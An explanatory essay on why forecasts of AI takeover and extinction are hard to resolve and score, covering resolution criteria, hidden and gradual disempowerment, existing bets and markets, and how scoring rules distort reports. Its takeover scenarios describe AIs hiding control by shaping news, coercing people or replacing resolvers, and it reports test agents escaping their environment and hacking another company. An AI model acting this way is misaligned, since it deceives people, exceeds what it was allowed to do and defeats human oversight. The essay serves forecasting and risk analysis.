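# Why forecasts of AI takeover are hard to verify: questions whose scorers might not survive

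## What does it take to settle a forecast about AI takeover?

AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. People forecast it by stating a probability, usually that it will happen by a given date. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their builders intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. People trust forecasts of rain or elections because someone checks them afterward, and whoever forecast badly loses points or money. If AI does take over, and especially if it kills everyone, there may be nobody able to check.

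### An ordinary question, from wording to payout

Suppose someone posts a question on a forecasting website in January about whether the leader of the opposition will be prime minister after the May election. The poster attaches *resolution criteria*, the written conditions under which the question counts as YES or NO. These cover mundane cases, such as a postponed vote or a leader who resigns on election night. Metaculus, a site with thousands of forecasters, likens these criteria to a legal contract. Two people who read the criteria differently are forecasting different things, and one will probably get a bad score through no fault of her own.

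A forecaster then enters a probability, such as 70%. This number may differ from her *credence*, the probability she actually assigns to the claim, because she might adjust it to look bold or cautious.

May comes, and the *resolver*, the person or body with the job of declaring the answer, looks at the evidence. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), the staff of that public forecasting site generally go by credible news reports, from Reuters or the BBC for instance. If the parties are still haggling over who will be prime minister, the staff push the closing date back. If the facts stay in dispute they can consult outside experts or void the question. Declaring the answer is the *resolution*. A question that closes without an answer is *annulled*, and nobody's forecast on it earns a score or a payment. (Metaculus keeps a separate label, "Ambiguous", for murky facts,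 but forecasters go unscored either way.)

A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* starts with a tempting but flawed rule, which scores each forecaster by the probability she assigned to the right answer. A forecaster whose credence in YES is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a *proper scoring rule*, she expects her best score when she reports her true credence. The *Brier score*, which GJ Open uses on a slightly different scale, is proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), and lower is better.

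Payments can depend on the resolver's answer, and they are made only after the resolver gives it. Two people can bet against each other. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers divide a prize pool among the forecasters according to their accuracy over many questions. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, say, $1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO, so a price of 70 cents works as a crowd forecast of roughly 70%.

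### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

Public discussion tends to combine every bad outcome into "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover are different events. Extinction means that no human remains alive. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Takeover means that AI systems gain control, whether or not anyone dies. A terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without takeover. AI systems might also take full control and keep people alive. Most people who work on the subject would call that an existential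 catastrophe, though someone who expected the AI systems to treat people well could dispute it.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguished two of these events in a statement that Axios quoted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence (AI smarter than the sharpest human minds) without more robust alignment. He treats mass death as a possibility, saying that in that case "most people could die".

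In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning ones that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He guesses that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25% and that, averaged across the possible outcomes, about half of the people alive would die. He doesn't put extinction higher mainly because keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough to keep people alive, and he thinks such a preference is about 85% likely. The remaining extinction risk comes mostly from industrial expansion that kills people anyway (about 15%), and less from the violence of the takeover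 itself or from AIs that actively want people dead.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The crux is whether the AIs would care about humans even a little. One reader replied that he could not honestly put the chance of that above 10 to 15%. By Greenblatt's reasoning, that would make extinction the usual result of a takeover.

So one person can give several different probabilities without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts AI takeover this century at 20% and accepts Greenblatt's guess of a 25% chance of extinction if a takeover happens. Her probability of extinction through takeover is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. If she counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe, and adds 4% for AI-made catastrophes in which no AI takes over, her probability of existential catastrophe is 24%. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as her p(doom).

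### Four requirements

To settle a question is to resolve it and then to score or pay the people who forecast on it. Four things have to be in place:

1. Someone exists after the event.
2. They can tell what happened.
3. They can record the answer, or pay out on it.
4. The forecaster still cares about the score or the money.

The requirement that the forecaster still cares is important because a score influences a forecast only through her anticipation of it. If she knows in January that she will have no use for points or money after a YES, the prospect of earning them gives her no reason to be careful about that answer. All four conditions hold dependably for the election, so people don't usually list them.

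Settling a forecast takes a resolver, knowledge of what happened, a means of recording it, and a forecaster to collect the reward. Human extinction would remove all four. Only administrators can resolve or annul a question on Metaculus, so a question about extinction would stay unresolved if extinction happened. Some question writers have tried to plan for this. *Will climate change wipe out humanity by 2100?*, a play-money market on Manifold, resolves NO if humanity is still around in 2100. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to whatever intelligent non-human beings exist, and the writer hopes they "will resolve it correctly". Even if they did, there would be no human forecaster to collect the reward.

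Greenblatt guesses that three in four AI takeovers would leave somebody alive, but it is hard to say whether the survivors could recognise what had happened. Even if everyone knew, recording a YES would take a website, a bank or a court that the new rulers allowed to keep working, and people who had just lost all say over the future might not care much about their place on a leaderboard. Each of these problems could hinder scoring slightly or prevent it altogether.

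In a near miss, AI systems try to take control and fail. Greenblatt points out that failed attempts could themselves kill many people, so the resolver might have to work with damaged records and distracted forecasters. Still, people remain in charge and can usually settle the question. They resolve it as NO, the same answer they would have recorded if no AI had attempted a takeover. Smaller warnings also go unrecorded. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI left their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A question on whether AI would take over by August 2026 would have resolved as NO with or without that incident.

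### Only one of the two answers is sure to arrive

If no AI takeover has happened by 2030, people can confirm the forecast "no takeover by 2030" when the date comes by checking that they still run their own affairs, though this check is only as reliable as their ability to spot a hidden takeover. The forecast "takeover by 2030" might never be confirmed even if it came true, because although survivors might be able to confirm a takeover, it could also leave no survivors.

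GJ Open generally closes a question about whether something will happen "by" a certain date as soon as it happens, so the question can resolve YES at any time before the deadline but can resolve NO only at the deadline. A question about human extinction can also resolve NO at its deadline, but it can never resolve YES, because nobody would be left to score it. The record of resolved extinction questions can therefore contain only NOs, however many questions people write and however good or bad the forecasts are.

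A NO does not necessarily refute the people who were worried. Someone who gave takeover a 10% chance expected a NO nine times out of ten. But no YES can ever be recorded to support her forecast or to count against even her most dismissive opponent.

A similar but more familiar problem is that some questions take decades to resolve. Metaculus gives as an example of good wording a question about the score of the United States in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Many of today's forecasters will have lost interest or died by then, but a successor can read the report and enter the score, whatever it is. The creator of another Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, promised to poll experts in 2100. When a user asked what would happen if he were dead, he answered that whoever was in charge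 should run the same poll. That works for a long wait, but only if somebody is in charge, which is presumably why the question is conditional on humanity surviving.

Other questions are vague. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because careful readers could disagree forever about whether a collapse had happened. Better drafting can fix vagueness, but it cannot ensure that someone survives to resolve a question about extinction, which may already be as clear as any on the site. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) asks Metaculus forecasters about one of the least ambiguous events imaginable. It closes on 2 January 2100, when an administrator will be able to enter NO if humans have survived, but nobody will be there to enter YES if they have not.

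A takeover question can have all three problems at once. "Control" is hard to define, and under Greenblatt's definition of extinction, the deaths can occur up to 300 years after the takeover that causes them.

### The argument of September 2026

Hubinger's figure came out during a public dispute. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, by Axios's count. Hubinger backed him the next day. Reporters then revisited older estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In October 2025, about 1,800 Metaculus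 forecasters collectively put the chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 at 1%.

Of these forecasts, only the Metaculus figure answers a question with written criteria. Amodei's "really, really badly" has no definition and no date. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, and "similarly bad outcomes" could cover a great deal. Hubinger named an event and a period, but "more than 10%" gives only a lower bound, and a scoring rule needs a specific probability. Within the week, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave his period correctly in the article but as "this decade" in the summary at the top, which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

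An editor could easily fix all of that. Hubinger's forecast might then read: "AI will have killed every human by 9 September 2036, probability 12%." Any forecasting site would accept that wording, but its staff could only ever enter NO, because if the forecast came true, none of them would be alive to enter YES.

Much of the public argument was about how to interpret such a number. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios suggested that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison conveys how alarming the number sounds, but an aircraft maker has a record of safe and failed flights to count, and nobody has a comparable record of AI takeovers. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist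 who advises the United Nations on AI, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock market listings.

Optimists replied, according to the Los Angeles Times, that most earlier doomsday scenarios, such as the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, had not played out, because people fix problems as they emerge. If Y2K had gone badly, plenty of people would have been left to report it, so that forecast could be tested. A forecast of extinction can't be tested in the same way, because nobody would be left to report that it had come true. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and anyone voting on it will have to decide how seriously to take the 10% long before 2036.

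## What if people survive a takeover but cannot recognise or report it?

An extinction question is easy to resolve as NO, because one living person is enough evidence. A takeover question is harder, because billions of people could be alive, with newspapers, banks and forecasting sites all running, and the resolver would still have to work out who controls the world. If AI systems do, they may also control the evidence she would use.

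### Control that passes gradually

A sudden seizure of power would at least give the scorer a date to look for. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any seizure.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people now. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies have to employ people and please them. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI systems come to do all this better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. People can go on voting and shopping, but nobody depends on their work any more, and they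 gradually lose their influence.

In the milder version, people may get richer. GDP grows, crime falls and public services improve. Elections still take place, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to propose, how to draft them and what the existing law means. An oversight board may need more AI to review the AI's decisions. In the severe version, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities even though economic statistics look strong.

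Suppose a question asks whether humans will have lost control by 2040. It would be hard to say on which day that happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation (a rough sign of whether humans can still follow it). A question writer could use any of these, but nobody knows where the tipping points are, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. If the writer chose 50% of GDP as the threshold, the question could be scored clearly, but people could still disagree about whether humans had lost control.

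*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios in which people gradually lose power, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted in the meantime. If progress stalled for a decade, people might have time to notice what was happening and reverse it.

Humanity could lose control years before anyone dies as a result. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 40% chance on humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If this happened, a resolver could correctly enter NO on an extinction question in January 2040, even though it was already too late to prevent extinction.

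### A takeover that nobody notices

AI systems that had gained control might prefer people not to know, at least while people could still resist. A resolver normally relies on credible news reports, but Kulveit and colleagues think people may come to get their news and analysis from AI systems. If the AIs in control also write and select the reports, a hundred reports are no better evidence than one. The resolver could turn to court records, bank balances or satellite pictures, but she would probably read those through software that the AIs might also control.

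Suppose a scorer starts with a 10% credence in takeover by the deadline and believes that four in five takeovers would leave the news looking normal. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 900 contain no takeover, 80 contain a hidden one and 20 contain a visible one. If the news looks normal at the deadline, she can rule out only the last 20, so her credence should fall only to 80/980, or about 8%. She will still enter NO, because she has no evidence for anything else. If she thought every takeover would be hidden, normal news shouldn't change her credence at all.

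The person scoring a question might also know the correct answer but be unable to enter it. AI systems in control could threaten her, lock her out of the website or replace her. If the creator of the Manifold poll planned for 2100 is dead by then, responsibility for it passes to whoever is in charge, and after a takeover that could be an AI.

Even free and well-informed people could disagree about whether a takeover had happened. Suppose that by 2060 most governments follow AI advice because the advice is good, and voters keep electing politicians who follow it. Some people would call that a takeover, and others sensible delegation. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human disempowerment as a possible catastrophe, but only if it makes the future "substantially worse" than it would have been under human control. To apply that test,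 a resolver would have to know how history would have gone otherwise.

### What question writers have settled for

Most question writers avoid this problem by counting living people. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful, bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for that fear, on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after the end of the world. Caplan published the terms, in Yudkowsky's words, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

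If there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins. The world counts as ended if there are none and an AI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's cosmic endowment (the resources in space that people could one day have used) to things of little humane value. A third party acceptable to both men judges ambiguous cases, mainly by what is happening to the cosmic endowment, because that is what Yudkowsky cares about, but can't overrule the clause about living humans. If everyone still seems to be walking around and nothing involving AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) is definitely known to have happened, the world counts as not ended, even if an AGI is fooling everybody.

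This makes the bet very easy to check, because either man can see on 1 January 2030 whether people are still alive. But Caplan would still win if an AI were running every government on Earth by then. These terms might suit someone who expects a takeover to leave no survivors, but someone who shares Greenblatt's view that three in four takeovers would leave people alive could be right about the takeover and still lose the bet.

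*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), sets a higher threshold. It defines AI-related extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. AI qualifies if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely "but for" its substantial involvement within the previous year. The advantage of this threshold is that 4,000 survivors could, in principle, resolve the question as YES, although they would first have to establish that fewer than 5,000 people were left. However, the one-year limit seems to exclude some extinctions caused by AI, such as one in which an AI made everyone infertile and then did nothing for 60 years.

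A Metaculus version of the question, lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, had drawn 76 forecasters by October 2025, and their collective forecast was 2%. At about the same time, the forecast on jzima's question about extinction from any cause was 1%. Both forecasts could be right if AI might reduce humanity to a few thousand people who then survive until 2100. More likely, they differ because different people forecast on each question.

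A question on Manifold resolves NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. It borrows a definition of "human" from Metaculus, under which a human must descend, through live births, from people living around the year 2000, or be able to have children with them. AI systems and software copies of human minds don't count. A single human anywhere in the observable universe is enough for a NO, provided that "the entities operating Metaculus" know about that person. One user, jack, pointed out that people who had bet on YES could still collect if everybody had been uploaded into software, because no biological humans would be left and the uploads could claim their play money.

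*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as humanity dying out, or world GDP staying below $1 trillion or the population below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100. No resolver could confirm such a collapse until about a million years from now. The definition also omits any takeover after which the economy booms and people survive in large numbers. Josh Rosenberg explained in a forum reply, collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that the team had struggled to write satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia. They had considered various definitions and agreed on this one with some of the people most concerned about AI.

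The same study did include a question about loss of control. Participants gave the year in which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had gained at least as big an advantage over people as people held over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the participants worried about AI and 2450 among the sceptics. This wording covers a future in which people live comfortably but have lost all power. But each forecaster resolves the question by deciding whether she agrees, and she might agree because people had happily handed decisions to good AI advisers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

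A question writer can also list specific losses of control that survivors could measure. McCaslin and colleagues' question on "administrative disempowerment" resolves YES if AI systems in some country do any of several things before 2030, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave it a 7.9% chance. However, an AI that ruled a country by advising its president would not need to do anything on the list.

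### Five cases

The table applies four of these wordings to five cases. Each case happens before the relevant deadline. The dictator in the last row is a human who rules the world through AI systems that obey him.

| Case | 2017 bet | Population below 5,000 because of AI | No human alive | AI has "displaced humans" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI suddenly kills everyone | World ended, but nobody can settle the bet | YES, but nobody can enter it | YES, but nobody can enter it | Nobody is left to agree |
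| AI rules and 3,000 people survive on the Earth's surface | Caplan wins | YES, if the survivors can enter it | NO | YES, if the forecaster survives and agrees |
| AI rules openly and billions live in comfort | Caplan wins | NO | NO | YES, if the forecaster agrees |
| AI rules in secret and billions live normally | Caplan wins | NO | NO | True, but the forecaster does not know it |
| A human dictator rules through AI | Caplan wins, even if the dictator deliberately kills everyone | NO, unless he leaves fewer than 5,000 alive | NO while he is alive | Probably NO, since a human is in charge |

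Questions and bets that count survivors would resolve differently if only a few thousand people were left. FRI's threshold treats 3,000 survivors as an extinction, while Manifold's question and the 2017 bet treat them as proof that there wasn't one.

The dictator case divides the questions differently. If the dictator used AI to kill all but 1,000 loyal followers, McCaslin and colleagues' question would resolve YES, because AI would be a proximate cause of the deaths, whoever gave the order. Caplan would win the 2017 bet. He would win even if the dictator also killed his followers and himself, because the terms exclude a human who deliberately ends the world with an AI under his control. They don't exclude someone who built an AGI and "turned it loose". Another Manifold market, on which organisation's AI would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity, assigns the blame to the developer of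 the system that contributed most. One possible answer is a terrorist's project using open-source tools. A resolver might therefore need to establish people's intentions after most of the witnesses had died.

All three wordings that count people give the answer NO in the two cases where AI rules over billions of people. The forecaster mentioned earlier put takeover this century at 20% and extinction through takeover at 5%, so the other 15 percentage points are takeovers with survivors. In those cases, unless fewer than 5,000 people survive, all three wordings give NO, and living people can honestly enter that answer. It is the correct answer to the question, but it would be wrong to read it as evidence that no takeover had happened.

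Some question writers prefer no answer to a misleading one. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves as "N/A" if humanity has clearly not survived. If the collapse of civilisation or a lack of data makes the question unresolvable, either it also resolves as N/A or Manifold's staff decide. But somebody has to notice that the data are missing, and a hidden takeover would make that difficult.

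### Disputes when everyone can see the evidence

Resolvers already struggle with questions even when nobody has deceived or threatened them. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit.

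When traders dispute an answer on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and those who hold more get more votes. Voters in the minority can lose some of their holdings, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect others to. In a dispute over whether an outfit counted as a suit, the holders settled on NO after more than $200 million had changed hands, which infuriated many traders. Everyone could see the photographs, but people disagreed about the meaning of "suit", and "control of the world" is much harder to define.

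Careful wording reduces the number of such disputes but doesn't eliminate them. *Mantic Monday*, from the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, discussed a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. The market's rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Thousands of markets resolve each month, so at least one will probably depend on an oddity like this. On Kalshi, another real-money market, a staff member with good judgement decides such cases. That is sensible for a case like the lift, but for a takeover question it would work only if that employee were still free to decide.

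A panel could share the responsibility for scoring. Many of the questions in *Long list of AI questions* refer to a "resolution council" that would give a subjective judgement where no clear source exists. Such a council could consider cases that a head count misses, including one in which people are comfortable but powerless. But forecasters would then have to predict the council's opinions, and an AI in control would need to persuade or replace only a few more people than if there were a single scorer.

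### Could an AI or an automatic contract do it?

AI systems already resolve some questions. In Manifold's *AI Singularity Props*, an AI searches the web and the social network X, adds new questions, clarifies their criteria and resolves them. When a user asked what would count as the company xAI announcing AGI, Manifold's AI replied that xAI would have to claim AGI in an official public statement, and that xAI's own definition would apply. This rule is reasonable for a question about an announcement, but it makes the answer depend entirely on what the company chooses to publish.

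An AI resolver could keep running after every human had died, so it might be able to enter YES when no human could. But people today would have to trust that the AI that took over would not alter the resolver, and that the resolver was not a copy of that AI. They would also have to trust its sources, because an honest AI misled by forged news would enter NO, just as an honest person would. The organiser of the 2100 poll on Manifold intends to include "superintelligences" among the experts he consults on whether people in 2023 should have expected AI to bring extinction or worse. If AI systems had taken over by then, they would have a stake in the answer.

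A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when certain conditions hold. It has no staff to threaten, but it can't observe the world, so something has to supply it with the answer. Polymarket pays out through smart contracts, and in the Zelenskyy case the UMA vote supplied the answer.

A contract could work without anyone reporting a catastrophe. For example, it might pay the YES side unless 1,000 named people signed a digital message every year. If everyone died, the signatures would stop and the contract would pay as long as the computers running it still had power, although nobody would be alive to spend the money. The contract would fail more easily if people survived a takeover. An AI could steal the signing keys or force people to use them. If the takeover was hidden, the AI wouldn't need to do either, because people who believed they were still in charge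 would sign as usual.

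## What happens to a score when one of the two answers can never be scored?

Forecasters know in advance that nobody could score or pay them after human extinction, and this changes which number promises them the best score.

### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

Take a forecaster whose credence in an event is p and who reports q. Her Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. She expects the first result with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is

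p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Lower scores are better, and the first term is smallest when q = p, so she does best by reporting her credence. If her credence is 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

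All this assumes that she values a good score as much after a YES as after a NO, which is reasonable for an election.

### When a YES counts for less

Let s be the *scoring weight*, meaning how much a score or payment after a YES counts for her, relative to one after a NO. For the election s is 1, and for extinction it is 0. She now wants to minimise

s·p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression is −2s·p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q. Setting it to zero gives her best report:

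q = s·p / (s·p + 1 − p).

With s = 1, the denominator is 1, and she reports her credence as before. With a credence of 20% and s = 0.5, her best report is about 11%, and with s = 0.1 it is about 2.4%. With s = 0, only (1 − p)q² is left, which is smallest at q = 0 whatever p is, so even someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone would get her best expected score by reporting 0%.

The formula is easier to remember in odds, because the best report is her true odds multiplied by s. A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so with s = 0.1 she should report odds of 1 to 40.

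| Scoring weight s | Credence 5% | Credence 20% | Credence 50% | Credence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% | 8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Weights between 0 and 1 matter for takeovers that leave survivors, because s is an average over all the outcomes that could follow a YES. If a takeover would kill half of the people alive, as Greenblatt guesses, a forecaster with an average chance of surviving has an s of at most 0.5, even if she would still care about the leaderboard as much as she does now. If she would care only a fifth as much, s is 0.1.

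The most worried forecasters gain the most from reporting a lower probability than they believe. If the question resolves NO, someone with a credence of 1% improves her score by only 0.0001 by reporting 0% instead. Someone with a credence of 20% improves hers by 0.04 by doing the same, 400 times as much.

### Other scoring rules give the same answer

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the right answer, and higher is better. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance scores −0.7, one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

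Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster maximises s·p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), which is highest at the same q as before. With a credence of 20% and s = 0.1, she should again report 2.4%. If s is 0, she should report 0%, because the infinite penalty for being wrong applies only in a world where she won't be around to receive it.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic and quadratic scores (the Brier score is quadratic) as examples of strictly proper rules, under which only reporting your honest credence gets the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that there are infinitely many such rules, but none of them would help. Dividing the two weights, s·p and 1 − p, by their sum gives q and 1 − q, the probabilities of someone whose honest credence is q. A strictly proper rule gives that person a reason to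 report q, and our forecaster faces the same calculation, so they also do best by reporting q.

Unequal weights can also push forecasts upward on ordinary questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied how GJ Open averaged Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving YES after two weeks, and otherwise resolves NO after a year. Forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the question resolves YES, but only 2/52 of it if the question resolves NO. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks, which is what the formula above gives for s = 26.

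The company behind GJ Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its professional forecasters worked on a platform with a proper scoring rule. GJ Open could fix the problem by giving less weight to questions that resolve early, which works because someone is there to record the early YES.

### What the price of an extinction share means

The same formula applies to traders. Suppose a share costs q dollars and pays $1 after a YES. The buyer gains 1 − q after a YES and loses q after a NO, so she breaks even when s·p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q. Solving for q gives the formula. With a credence of 20% and s = 0.1, she should pay no more than 2.4 cents.

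With s = 0 she shouldn't pay anything, because nobody would be left to spend the dollar when it arrived. If all traders reasoned this way, the price would be near zero whether they thought extinction impossible or very likely, so a low price is not evidence of a low probability.

Yet prices on Manifold are often well above zero. Users once argued over whether 14% was absurd for human extinction before 2030. A reply to *AI Doom Markets*, a post that lists many such markets, called them "mana-weighted polls", because traders in many of them can't benefit from a YES. (Mana is Manifold's play money. One market on the list is about whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.)

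The LessWrong forum user scrooge mcduck also compared these prices to opinion polls and pointed out that the people who could correct them have little reason to do so. Suppose the price of extinction by 2040 is 10%. A NO share costs 90 cents and pays $1 in about 13 years, a return of roughly 0.8% a year. Someone certain that humanity would survive could probably earn more elsewhere, so she might not buy the NO shares that would push the price below 10%.

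The price can mean even less when neither side can collect winnings. Manifold's question *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* can only be resolved on its merits after everyone is dead. Between April and May 2026, the price for OpenAI doubled from 24% to 48% while the number of traders rose from eight to nine, so one person with a little play money could well have caused the change.

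### Money that is worth more in some worlds than others

Economists call the general problem *state-dependent utility*, meaning that how much a person values a payoff depends on the state of the world in which she receives it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives an example that resembles extinction. You want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She believes a certain candidate will win, but she sees his victory as an irreversible disaster and wouldn't care about any payoff she received after it. Her bets will therefore mislead you about what she believes.

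The best-known case comes from the economist Robert Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he would value money differently if she died. This case was awkward for Savage's theory of how to infer people's probabilities from their choices between bets. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), Savage conceded that "the problem is serious" but was willing to accept it until he had something better.

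A bet reveals only the product of the probability of an outcome and the value of money in it. If a forecaster reports 2.4%, nobody can tell from the report alone whether she has a credence of 2.4% and an s of 1, a credence of 20% and an s of 0.1, or a credence of 71% and an s of 0.01. An earlier version of Tsakas's paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), likewise states that infinitely many combinations of belief and utility would explain any report strictly between 0 and 1, some with beliefs above the report and some with beliefs below it.

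Extinction is the extreme case. In Savage's theory, an event is *null* for someone who doesn't care what she receives if it happens, and the theory assigns null events a probability of zero. Extinction is null for anyone who has no use for money after it, so the theory would assign her a zero probability of extinction even if she thought it almost certain.

Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, compared three ways of getting a probability out of an expert: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, all three reveal her true credence. If its value changes as she gets richer, and she has another stake in the event, all three can misstate her credence. Extinction makes every dollar worthless, so it distorts the forecasts even of an expert who otherwise values every dollar equally.

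### Possible repairs

Tournament organisers could make honesty the best policy again by giving a YES more weight, but only if they knew s, which differs from person to person and which nobody can observe. If s were 0.1, they would multiply every score after a YES by 10. But if a forecaster's s was really 0.5, that multiplier would make 56% her best report for a credence of 20%. If s is 0, no multiplier makes any difference.

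Organisers could instead annul the question after a catastrophe, but that also sets s = 0. Forecasters still earn a score after a NO and nothing after a YES, so the best report is still 0%. Annulment does work for questions about something other than survival. In September 2025, Manifold's market on why humanity is still alive in 2035, which is annulled if humanity isn't alive then, had "AI winter" (a long stall in AI progress) at 33% and "benign superintelligence" at 27%. Traders have a reason to be honest about those numbers because they only need to consider worlds in which someone can pay them. But the prices of the market's four answers add up to 100% whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, so they can't be used to estimate that chance.

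A forecaster could also name an heir or a charity to receive her winnings. This might raise s for a takeover with survivors, because a forecaster who no longer cared about her own score might still want other people to have food. After extinction, there would be no heirs and nobody to run a charity, even one for wild animals.

Economists have better tools for forecasters who dislike risk, but these don't help either. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes one, which is to choose the payments so that the forecaster's satisfaction, rather than the money, follows a proper rule. This works only if more money brings her more satisfaction, and after extinction every sum brings the same amount. Another tool is to pay in lottery tickets, but as *Identification of misreported beliefs* explains, this still assumes the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens.

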